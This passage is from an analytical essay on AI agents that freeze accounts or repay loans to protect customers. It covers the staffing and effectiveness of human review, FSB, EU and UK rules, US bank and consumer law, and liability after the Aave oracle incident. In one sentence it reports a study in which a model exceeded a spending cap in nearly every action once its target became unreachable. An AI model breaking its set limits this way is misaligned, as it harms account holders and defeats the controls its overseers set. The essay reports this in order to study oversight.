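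| Loss expected in days | Postponed transfer: notify the holder and wait for an objection | Freeze: a person approves first, and the holder can appeal |

### How many reviewers approval takes

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accounts, its agent flags 2% of them each day, and a review takes five minutes. The number of reviewers it needs is:

100,000 × 0.02 × 5 minutes ÷ 480 minutes in a working day = 20.8

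That means 21 people who review cases for eight hours without a break. If each spends six of those hours reviewing, the operator needs 28 people, or 39 to cover weekends as well. At 30 dollars an hour, the 28 cost about 6,700 dollars a day, or 3.36 dollars per review. This adds little to the cost of a freeze, which is 150 dollars. For a repayment that costs 10 dollars, it raises the action threshold from 8% to 10%.

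If the market falls and the number of flags rises tenfold, to 20,000 a day, the original 21 reviewers have about 30 seconds for each case. To keep five minutes per case, the operator would need 208 reviewers, and it can't hire and train the extra 187 in an afternoon.

The team could instead keep to five minutes per case and let the rest wait. It would review about 2,000 cases a day, and after three days about 54,000 would be waiting. Once the market calmed, the team could handle only 16 more cases a day than arrived, so clearing the backlog would take over nine years. A team of 30 would need about two months. By then most of the loans would have recovered or failed, so a team just large enough for ordinary days provides almost no review in a crisis.

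Human review matters most in a crisis, when the agent moves more money, conditions differ from those its model was trained on, and one fault can affect thousands of people. But a crisis can also produce too many cases to review individually. In 2020, a surge in reports of stolen benefits made individual reviews unmanageable for Bank of America, and it let a filter reject claims.

An operator can make better use of the same reviewers by choosing which cases they see. If 500 of the 20,000 flags are for proposed freezes and the rest are for proposed repayments, 21 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each freeze and five on each of about 1,000 repayments. The other 18,500 repayments would go ahead without approval, so the operator would need other ways to limit the harm from mistaken ones.

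### Whether reviewers improve decisions

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, because some of the interventions they refuse may be needed. For example, a repayment might cost 40 dollars and save an average of 130.50 dollars when the loan would otherwise fail. Refusing it saves 40 dollars if it is needless but loses 90.50 dollars on average if it is needed. The table compares a careful reviewer, who refuses 70% of needless repayments and 10% of needed ones, with a hurried reviewer, who refuses 20% of both. The shares of correct flags come from the earlier example of a detector at two base rates.

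| Flags that are right | Effect of careful review, per flag | Effect of hurried review, per flag |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | +17 dollars | +0.50 dollars |
| 81% | −2 dollars | −13 dollars |

Careful review is worth far more than it costs when most flags are wrong. When four in five flags are right, even careful review makes matters slightly worse, because there are few needless repayments to stop. Hurried review is almost useless in the first case and expensive in the second. An operator that improves its forecasts should therefore reconsider whether requiring human approval still helps.

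Experiments also give reason to doubt that adding a person improves a decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person tended to help where people alone were better than the system, and to do harm where the system was better.

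Seeing a forecast may also change reviewers' priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on applications for government loans. Seeing a risk assessment made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A reviewer who sees "60% chance of insolvency" at the top of a case might likewise give too little weight to the harm of a freeze.

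Two studies of professionals at work are more encouraging, though only in part. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better.

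The hotline staff may have noticed errors because they had their own information from the call and from family records. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used lacks that advantage. The results for judges suggest that an operator should measure each reviewer's decisions separately, since an average would hide the few who improve on the algorithm. None of these four studies gives an error rate for reviewers of frozen accounts or loan repayments.

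### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB opened its draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and published the final text, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 October. The tenth of its 12 practices concerns human oversight. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

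According to the draft, oversight is effective only if people have the "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It recommends that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and have people who did not design a system monitor it once it is in use. For agents that handle customers' money, it suggests requiring human approval or two separate authorisations for transactions above a set value, recording every transaction, and giving the agents no direct access to payment systems. Firms can also define what triggers a switch from one form of oversight to another.

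The draft's section on oversight sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. A bank could therefore follow the draft's suggestion on approvals and still give reviewers only 30 seconds per case.

It does advise firms to look for rubber-stamping, where staff consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. The approval rate alone is a poor test, because a reviewer who approves 98% of freezes may be inattentive, or the agent may be right 98% of the time. An operator could find out which by adding cases with known answers. If a reviewer approves 18 of 20 clearly mistaken freezes, their high approval rate is a problem.

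The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists comments from more than 120 organisations and individuals, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa, many banking associations and the campaign group Finance Watch. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents after the consultation, citing the comments, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents bring.

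Under the final text, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. This is more useful for protective interventions than a limit based on value alone. A 5,000-dollar repayment may be trivial to a wealthy borrower, while a freeze on 300 dollars may stop someone buying food. An operator of a protective agent might require approval if:

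- the agent proposes to freeze an account that receives wages or benefits
- a repayment would leave less than a month's rent
- the account data are more than a day old
- the agent wants to act on far more accounts than usual

These triggers also have to fit the number of reviewers. If they select 0.2% of accounts on an ordinary day, 21 reviewers have 50 minutes for each case, and still have five minutes if the number of cases rises tenfold. The last trigger could send thousands of cases to reviewers at once, so it would be better for it to pause new actions while one person looks for a common fault.

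The draft had also advised firms to adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text drops this comparison and tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they receive new tools or prompts.

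Comparing an agent to a new employee has some merit, since both need limited access, a named supervisor and a record of their work. But a manager who trusts an employee after a good first year assumes that the employee won't change much in the second. That assumption is unsafe for an agent whose operator can change its model or instructions overnight. Ling and colleagues found that even an unchanged model could stay within a cap for ten rounds, then exceed it in nearly every action once its target became impossible to meet. An agent can also repeat the same mistake on 10,000 accounts in a morning, much faster than an employee who handles one customer at a time.

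### Does approval make an intervention safe?

It is tempting to treat any intervention that a person has approved as safe. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The reviewer has time to examine the case before the loss occurs.
2. The reviewer has the information that separates a needed intervention from a needless one.
3. The reviewer is competent to judge that information.
4. The reviewer has the authority to refuse.

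If all four premises hold, the reviewer will refuse harmful interventions, leaving only safe ones. If each premise held independently in 90% of cases, all four would hold in only 66%.

A human reviewer can establish that an intervention is justified on the information available, but can't remove the uncertainty in the forecast. If the forecast chance of insolvency is 31%, a well-informed reviewer may be right to approve a 40-dollar repayment, yet about two in three such repayments will be unnecessary. Approval also doesn't help accounts that the agent failed to flag.

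The fourth premise leaves out incentives, which the FSB's draft includes. A reviewer may have full authority to refuse a freeze but still expect blame if a released account later fails. A needless freeze harms a customer the reviewer will probably never meet.

#### A top-up needed within minutes

During a crash, an agent might propose using 1,000 dollars of a borrower's savings to repay part of a loan with a health factor of 1.02. Human reviewers can't assess the proposal promptly if thousands of other borrowers need help at the same time. At 200% annualized volatility, the loan has a 19% chance of being liquidated during a half-hour wait.

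A human reviewer has only some of the information and competence needed to judge an intervention. The reviewer can see the price of ether and the size of the debt, but not whether the borrower needs the 1,000 dollars for rent. A trained person can spot a wrong price or an absurd amount, but ordinary code could check both faster. The person also has no obvious advantage over the model in forecasting the next hour of the market.

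If the agent does nothing until someone answers, silence has the same effect as refusal, so the reviewer's authority to refuse adds little, and any loan the team doesn't reach stays exposed. If the agent goes ahead when nobody answers within five minutes, the step is only a delay and should not count as approval. Approval by the operator's staff is therefore a weak safeguard for an urgent top-up, and a limit agreed with the borrower beforehand would be a stronger one.

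#### An account freeze

Human approval works better for a spending freeze than for a top-up. Suppose that, four days before rent is due, an agent predicts that a customer will run out of money and proposes to block all spending. The reviewer has days to decide, and a mistaken freeze could harm the customer far more than a needless top-up.

Getting the reviewer enough information is the harder condition to meet. The reviewer may see from the account that the customer's income has stopped, but not that a new job starts on Monday. The reviewer can take the time to phone and find out, but a customer who answers can usually also agree to a milder step, such as moving the rent money to a separate account, which often makes the freeze unnecessary.

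Human involvement alone is not enough to prevent mistaken interventions. Wells Fargo froze the accounts of more than a million customers even though employees reviewed the cases its system flagged. The regulator's order does not give the number of accounts employees released, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes they caught.

Reviewers can also lack authority in practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice among British firms. According to the summary in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for what, and staff had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged. A reviewer in such a firm may see that a freeze is wrong without knowing whom to tell.

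Reviewers may also become less competent. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks in the FSB's final report. A reviewer who has approved forecasts for three years without assessing an account from scratch may no longer be able to tell when a forecast is wrong. The operator could have reviewers judge some cases before they see the agent's recommendation, which would keep them in practice and show whether their judgment adds anything to the agent's.

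### Consent, notice and automatic reversal

If the operator's staff can't approve an action in time, the account holder may be able to approve it in advance. A borrower might allow repayments of up to 1,500 dollars a week when the health factor falls below 1.10, as long as 2,000 dollars remain in savings. The repayment of 1,050 dollars in the earlier ether example would fall within these limits, so the agent could make it in seconds.

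Advance consent lets borrowers, who know how much a needless repayment would hurt them, decide before anyone is panicking. However, its value depends on the limits they set. A borrower who clicks "protect my account" without setting an amount or a reserve has agreed to almost any action the agent might take. Consent also becomes outdated when the borrower's life changes or, given the FSB's warning about new tools and prompts, when the agent changes. Permission for a program that repays debt shouldn't automatically extend to a new version that can sell collateral.

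The case against relying on consent is that people may choose badly. Most of the Mexican pawnshop customers who were given a choice declined monthly payments, which the trial suggests would have saved them money. An operator can reduce this problem by offering tested default limits that customers can change. This is a reasonable compromise for repayments but too weak a basis for account freezes, because few people can imagine, when they open an account, what losing access to it would be like.

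An agent can give the account holder notice of what it plans to do, then go ahead after a short delay unless they object. Waiting a day adds little risk for a loan with a health factor of 1.10, which has about a 2% chance of reaching liquidation in that time at 80% volatility. At 1.02 the chance is 64%, so the agent has to give notice before the health factor falls that low or not rely on notice.

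Giving borrowers notice makes use of information that no reviewer has. Suppose the agent announces 1,000 repayments, of which 29% are needed, and 60% of borrowers read the message in time. If four in five readers facing a needless repayment object, and three in ten facing a needed one do, the objections stop about 340 needless repayments but leave about 50 loans without needed protection. At the earlier costs, the objections save about 9,000 dollars overall, and the operator needs no reviewers. As with staff review, the result is worse when most flags are right. If 81% of the repayments were needed, objections at the same rates would lose about 9,500 dollars.

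A user's failure to respond to a message is weak evidence that they agree. The Mint reminders worked mainly for users with higher incomes, so an agent that treats an unread message as permission may intervene most freely in the accounts of people who are already struggling. Notice alone is suitable for postponing a transfer or making a small repayment, but an operator should get the user's explicit consent or an independent review before freezing an account.

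Automatic reversal limits how long a mistake lasts. An agent might freeze an account for 24 hours, after which the freeze ends unless a reviewer renews it. This matters most when there are too few reviewers. If an agent froze 20,000 accounts in a day and staff could review only 2,000, about 18,000 freezes would end without review, whereas freezes that lasted until someone lifted them would keep those customers locked out. The drawback is that some accounts reopen when a longer freeze would have prevented a loss.

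A repayment is harder to reverse automatically. The agent would need permission to borrow the money again, which operators have good reason to withhold, and the new debt would make the loan as risky as it was before. The borrower can instead decide whether to borrow again once the market is calmer. A forced sale is even harder to reverse because the price may have risen by the time the agent buys the assets back. A promise to reverse the sale protects the account holder only if the operator also covers the price difference and any fees and tax.

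## Who answers for the agent's actions

When a bank lifts a mistaken freeze, the customer can spend again, but may still want to know why the agent acted and who will pay for the harm. People who ask who is responsible for an agent may want any of four things. An explanation gives the reasons for an action, correction stops or reverses it, and compensation pays for harm that correction can't repair. Punishment imposes a cost on whoever was at fault, so that they and others take more care. Who can provide each depends on who runs the agent:

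| | A bank's own agent | An agent the customer brings | An agent run for a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The bank | The agent's provider, since the bank may see only a login | The company that runs the software |
| Correction | The bank | The bank, or the recipient once the money has left | The protocol's emergency team or its voters |
| Compensation | The bank | Often nobody, under current US rules | The protocol's treasury, if voters agree |
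| Punishment | A regulator or a court | A regulator, if it has power over the provider | Voters, who can end a contract |

### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a firm makes about a person by automated means alone, if they have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Freezing the account that receives someone's wages would almost certainly count, while sending an alert would not. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't protect companies, so a small business with a frozen account can't use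 it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 made it harder for a bank to avoid these duties by buying its forecasts from another company and having an employee make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain the score.

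A company that supplies a bank with insolvency forecasts may therefore have duties to the bank's customers. The court did not say how closely a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it, but the German court had found that lenders refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The judgment also suggests that Article 22 would still apply to the agent's freezes if the bank's own reviewers approved nearly all those it proposed, although the court did not decide that point.

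A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), clarified what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that such a customer can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. For example, a bank could tell a customer that the agent froze the account because no wages had arrived since May, and would not have done so if the balance had been above 400 euros.

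Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial losses and distress, and the firm escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Regulators can fine a firm that violates Article 22 up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. For protective interventions, this probably means:

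| Intervention | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a consumer's credit line on a forecast of default | Yes | The model evaluates creditworthiness |
| Freezing a personal account on a forecast of unpaid debts | Probably | The forecast resembles a credit score |
| Freezing an account on suspicion of fraud | No | The fraud exception applies |
| Moving savings to cover next week's bills | Unclear | A cash-flow forecast need not judge creditworthiness |
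| Repaying a loan because its collateral is losing value | Probably not | The model evaluates the collateral, not the person |

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so the classification is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. In Europe, even a fraud filter like the one behind Wells Fargo's mass freezes would fall under the Act's fraud exception. A fixed rule to repay at a health factor of 1.10 is outside the Act altogether, because software that only follows rules written by people does not meet its definition of an AI system.

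Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each action, so a bank could let an agent freeze accounts by itself while trained staff monitor it, if the GDPR allowed the freezes.

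These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act will give people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions and provides for fines, but it creates no right to compensation. A customer who wants compensation for a mistaken freeze will still have to rely on the GDPR, the contract or national law.

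### Senior managers in Britain

Under British law, people also generally have the right to know that a firm is using automated decision-making and to request human review, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). In financial services, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, Addleshaw Goddard explains, regulators can act against an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their part of the business.

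If a bank's agent moved a customer's savings the day before the rent was due and caused an overdraft, that harm would be foreseeable. The responsible manager would have to show what the bank had done to prevent it, such as testing the agent on customers with irregular pay. Buying the agent from a supplier would not be a defence. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA said in November 2026 that responsibility for compliance stays with the firm and its senior managers, whoever built the system.

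It is less clear which steps are reasonable for an agent whose behaviour can change after launch. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, considered this in a report on AI in retail finance that the regulator published on 6 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes his finding that the regulatory framework "remains sound". According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no firm that took part wanted to change senior managers' accountability, but many wanted guidance on how to comply. The seven recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) include monitoring the move to autonomous systems and laying the foundations for "agentic finance", in which agents act for firms and consumers.

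Mills defends personal accountability, arguing that it can stop firms from treating penalties as just another cost. Suppose a faulty freezing policy saves a bank £10 million a year but carries a 10% chance each year of a £40 million fine. The expected fine is £4 million a year, so a bank that considered only money would keep the policy. A manager who could lose their career has a stronger reason to end it. Fear of that loss could also make managers block useful agents, or add reviewers mainly to have someone else to blame.

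Punishing a manager also doesn't repay the customer. To seek compensation, the customer can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. In the survey that accompanied the Mills report, 67% of consumers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes the report's point that customers may not know whether to blame the firm, the company behind the model, a platform or an agent. If the agent is the bank's own, the simplest solution would be for the bank to handle the complaint and pay the customer, then recover what it can from its suppliers.

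The regime has been tested little on agents that act alone. In an FCA and Bank of England survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA is embedding six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. It also plans a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, and will extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would be especially useful for protective agents, since a freeze that staff cancel within a minute may reveal the same fault as one that lasts a month.

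### A lender who "deems itself insecure"

American commercial law has long limited when lenders may act on a fear of default. A loan contract may let the lender demand early repayment or more collateral whenever it "deems itself insecure". Under section 1-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with some variations, the lender may use such a term only if it believes in good faith that the prospect of payment is impaired. New York's version, published by the State Senate as *Option to Accelerate at Will*, requires the borrower to prove that the lender lacked good faith. The rule does not apply to loans that the lender may call in at any time for any reason.

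A lender that relies on a model's score to support that belief would have to point to its staff's beliefs, because software has none. It could argue that its managers had tested the model, believed that borrowers above a certain score were in trouble, and applied that belief in advance to every such borrower. This argument seems reasonable if the model is well calibrated and its data are correct. It is weaker if the model used another customer's missed payments by mistake, because nobody at the lender had considered the real borrower.

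The outcome may depend on the state. New York defines good faith as honesty, so a lender that sincerely trusted a poor model might win. Most states also require the lender to follow reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, so a borrower there could argue that a fair lender would have checked the score before calling in the loan. Under either definition, the lender would face strong evidence against it if its staff knew the model was faulty, or if it called in only the loans whose low interest rates it regretted.

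The word "impaired" also suggests that the borrower's prospects have worsened. Suppose a lender's break-even threshold is 8%, and its model estimated a borrower's chance of default at 8% both when the loan began and today. Acting might make financial sense, but the lender accepted that risk when it made the loan. A rise from 8% to 31% would be much better evidence of impairment. But the score would be poor evidence if the borrower would default mainly because the lender demanded repayment.

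The burden of proof is a serious obstacle for borrowers because the lender holds the model, the data and the threshold. New York already reverses that burden for consumer leases. *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-A-109*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a party that demands early payment to prove its own good faith. It would make sense to do the same whenever a lender calls in a consumer loan because of an automated score.

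### Banks that block customers' agents

A customer may instead bring an agent from another company and give it the password to their account. Meta launched one such assistant, Muse, in September 2026. In October, several large American banks announced or confirmed restrictions, which The Paypers, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describe:

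| Bank | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not operate customers' accounts | "Rogue agents" and shared passwords put customers and the bank at risk |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits | Nobody has settled who is liable, and a person should approve money leaving an account |
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Protection of accounts and information |
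| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents may not use its platforms | Risks from third-party agents |

JPMorgan and Citi still let customers share data such as balances through approved services, so an outside agent can warn a JPMorgan customer that a rent payment will bounce on Friday, but it can't move savings to prevent that.

Banks are concerned about security because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. But the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. A source familiar with Morgan Stanley told Reuters that the bank had not observed rogue agents in its systems. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks attempts by unauthorised agents to move client money 10 to 20 times a week, though clients may have wanted some of those transfers. Its chief executive said the number was not high.

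Banks also profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warned that agents could move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking would gain $320 to $490 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Critics can fairly ask whether the restrictions are meant to protect customers or to stop them from moving their deposits.

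JPMorgan's block on outside AI agents may protect both customers' security and the bank's deposits. The bank is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. It evidently does not object to automatic transfers when it controls the agent, which is consistent with both a concern for security and a wish to keep the money in-house. A better test of motive would be whether a bank accepts an outside agent that can send at most 500 dollars a month, and only to the customer's own verified account at another bank. Such an agent could hardly steal anything but could take deposits away, so a bank that refused it would need a reason other than preventing theft.

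Theo Wasserberg of the financial software company Embat proposes something similar in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). Businesses already let other people use their accounts under mandates with set limits, and he wants agents to hold such mandates in digital form instead of passwords. The bank could then recognise the agent, reject a payment above its limit and cancel its access without locking out the customer. The Mills report also favours limited mandates that customers can revoke. It warns that firms unsure who is liable for an outside agent's mistakes will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. That may be too slow for a loan close to liquidation.

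### Customers who share a password

Wells Fargo allows outside agents, but under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, customers use them at their own risk and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). JPMorgan blocks such agents but has still written a similar term into an agreement that takes effect in January 2027.

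Under Regulation E, federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to 50 dollars if they quickly report a lost or stolen card or code. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. It does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's definition of an access device includes codes, so a password would normally count.

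Regulation E does not mention AI agents, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, as the text in Lexaris shows. An agent's transfer would therefore likely be treated as started either by the customer, using the software as a tool, or by the company behind the agent, to which the customer had given the password. The customer probably bears the loss either way. When a relative or co-worker who has the customer's card takes more than the customer allowed, the regulation's official commentary makes the customer fully liable until they notify the bank. The same rule would probably apply to an agent that spent 900 dollars when the customer had allowed 200.

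The requirement that the consumer receive no benefit causes another problem for protective interventions. If an agent uses a customer's savings to repay their credit card, their debt falls by the same amount. The bank could argue that this is a benefit, even if the agent had no permission and the customer then missed a rent payment.

Customers still have some protection. Once a customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer act, any later transfer it makes is unauthorised. The customer should also change the password, because the bank may not recognise the agent. The official commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device by fraud or robbery, which could help a customer whose agent gave the password to a criminal. Banks can't increase a customer's liability because the customer was negligent, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer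 Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

A bank can't remove these protections through its terms, because the underlying statute forbids consumers to waive their rights. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) also notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal law. A term that makes customers responsible for an agent they authorised adds little to Regulation E, but a term that held them responsible for its actions after they had withdrawn permission would conflict with the regulation. Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts.

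The agent's provider could pay instead. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Muse includes free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, which seems to be aimed mainly at purchases. Another model is Britain's refund rule for people tricked by fraudsters into sending money. The customer's payment firm must refund them in most cases, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the firm that received the money. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents similarly. Applying the rule to an agent's mistakes where there was no fraud would be harder to justify, since the receiving firm may have done nothing wrong and the money may have paid a real debt.

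### The Aave refund

Aave's token holders vote on proposals and approve contracts with the outside companies that do much of its work. It has no bank behind it and no conventional owner. Chaos Labs, whose agent set the faulty price cap that caused the wrongful liquidations of March 2026, accepted responsibility as the oracle's operator but did not offer to pay. The compensation plan in its *Post-Mortem* used whatever money the service providers could recover and took the rest from Aave's treasury.

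TokenLogic, another of Aave's service providers, proposed the refund on 11 March, one day after the incident. The proposal's summary lists a refund of 512.19 ETH and a net cost to the treasury of 357.56 ETH. The detailed specification lists 513.19 ETH and 358.56 ETH, apparently because it includes a 1 ETH goodwill allowance. A company that assembles blocks of transactions had returned 141.60 ETH, and Aave had kept 13.32 ETH in liquidation fees. One of the traders involved later returned 41.62 ETH, which reduced the net cost to 316.94 ETH, about 62% of the refund.

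The proposal would let Aave's finance committee pay each borrower once voters approved it. The discussion below the proposal records the money recovered but no payment to borrowers, so these figures are planned payments, which borrowers may not have received.

The borrowers quickly got an explanation and a corrected price, and a compensation proposal the next day. Whether to punish those responsible was more contentious. One forum member supported the refund but objected that service providers would have no financial reason to test their work if the treasury always paid for their mistakes. That member wanted Aave to pay the borrowers at once and then recover the full amount from whoever was responsible, either directly or by deducting it from their fees. Borrowers would then not have to wait while the companies argued over fault. Another member questioned why the proposal was going straight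 to a binding vote without the usual earlier stages.

Charging the treasury is partly fair to the token holders, because they authorised the agent, could have demanded a test first, and collect revenue from the protocol. But those who voted against the agent share the cost with those who supported it, while the company best placed to prevent the error may lose only its reputation.

### Strict liability or fault

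Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it was careless. American courts often explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, under which a party is at fault if it left out a precaution and

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

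LlamaRisk estimates that the March oracle update caused a loss of $1.03 million. If one update in 400 would cause a loss that large, a test that catches the error is worth up to $2,575 per update. Running each update on a copy of the blockchain would almost certainly cost less, so on these assumptions an operator that skipped the test would be at fault.

One argument for strict liability is that an operator's carelessness is hard to prove. A customer can show that an agent emptied their account, but only the operator knows what it tested. Even experts may disagree, as Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk did over the March fault. Under strict liability, the customer wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court might never think of, including using the agent less often. The operator can also spread the cost over all its customers, whereas one customer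 may have to bear a whole month's lost rent.

The main objection to making operators refund needless repayments is that a repayment can be the correct decision even if it proves needless. Suppose an agent makes 100 repayments, each when the borrower has a 50% chance of liquidation. Each repayment costs the borrower 40 dollars, and each liquidation would cost 150. The repayments prevent 87% of the 50 liquidations expected without them, so the borrowers gain 2,525 dollars overall, but the other 50 repayments are needless. An operator that had to refund those would pay 2,000 dollars and receive nothing for the liquidations it prevented, so it would stop offering protection.

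A supporter of strict liability can reply that the operator could charge 20 dollars per repayment to fund the refunds. The borrowers would still gain 2,525 dollars as a group, and would in effect be insuring one another against false alarms. This works if the borrowers agree to the fee and can tell afterwards which repayments were unnecessary. They can often tell with a loan on Aave, but it is rarely clear whether a bank account needed to be frozen.

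Fault-based liability lets an operator act on a good forecast without having to pay every time the forecast turns out wrong. It also encourages testing, because an operator that can prove it took care has a defence. But customers harmed by a careful operator's mistake bear the loss themselves. The problem is worse with new technology, because even a reasonable operator may not have looked for the unfamiliar defect that harms the first customers.

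An EU directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a late fee. Of the existing liability models, the GDPR's is probably the closest to what protective agents need, since it requires the firm to prove that it was not responsible.

It would be sensible to treat errors of execution differently from errors of prediction. An agent makes an error of execution when it exceeds its permission, uses a wrong balance or carries out only half of a linked action. The operator should pay for the resulting loss whether or not it was careless, because no customer agreed to that risk and a court can identify the error without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If the agent did what the customer had allowed and only the forecast was wrong,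 the operator should pay unless it can show that it had tested the forecast and set a reasonable threshold. Punishment should require fault in both cases, since an operator that had taken every sensible precaution would have nothing to correct.

Strict liability for execution errors would do little to compensate customers if the operator couldn't pay. A single fault affecting thousands of customers could lead to claims larger than a small company's assets, so a small operator would need insurance or a reserve before launching the agent.

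### Records that can settle a dispute

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that once an agent can start a payment, others need to know who authorised it, what limits applied and how to reconstruct it afterwards. Banks often lack this information about outside agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. For a protective intervention, the operator needs five records:

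| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The probability, the period it covers, the model version and the time | What did the agent predict before it acted? |
| Threshold | The value in force, the costs behind it and who approved it | Was the forecast high enough to justify acting? |
| Permission | The account holder's limits and any later change or withdrawal | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
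| Data | The balances, prices and payments used, with their sources and ages | Were the inputs correct and recent? |
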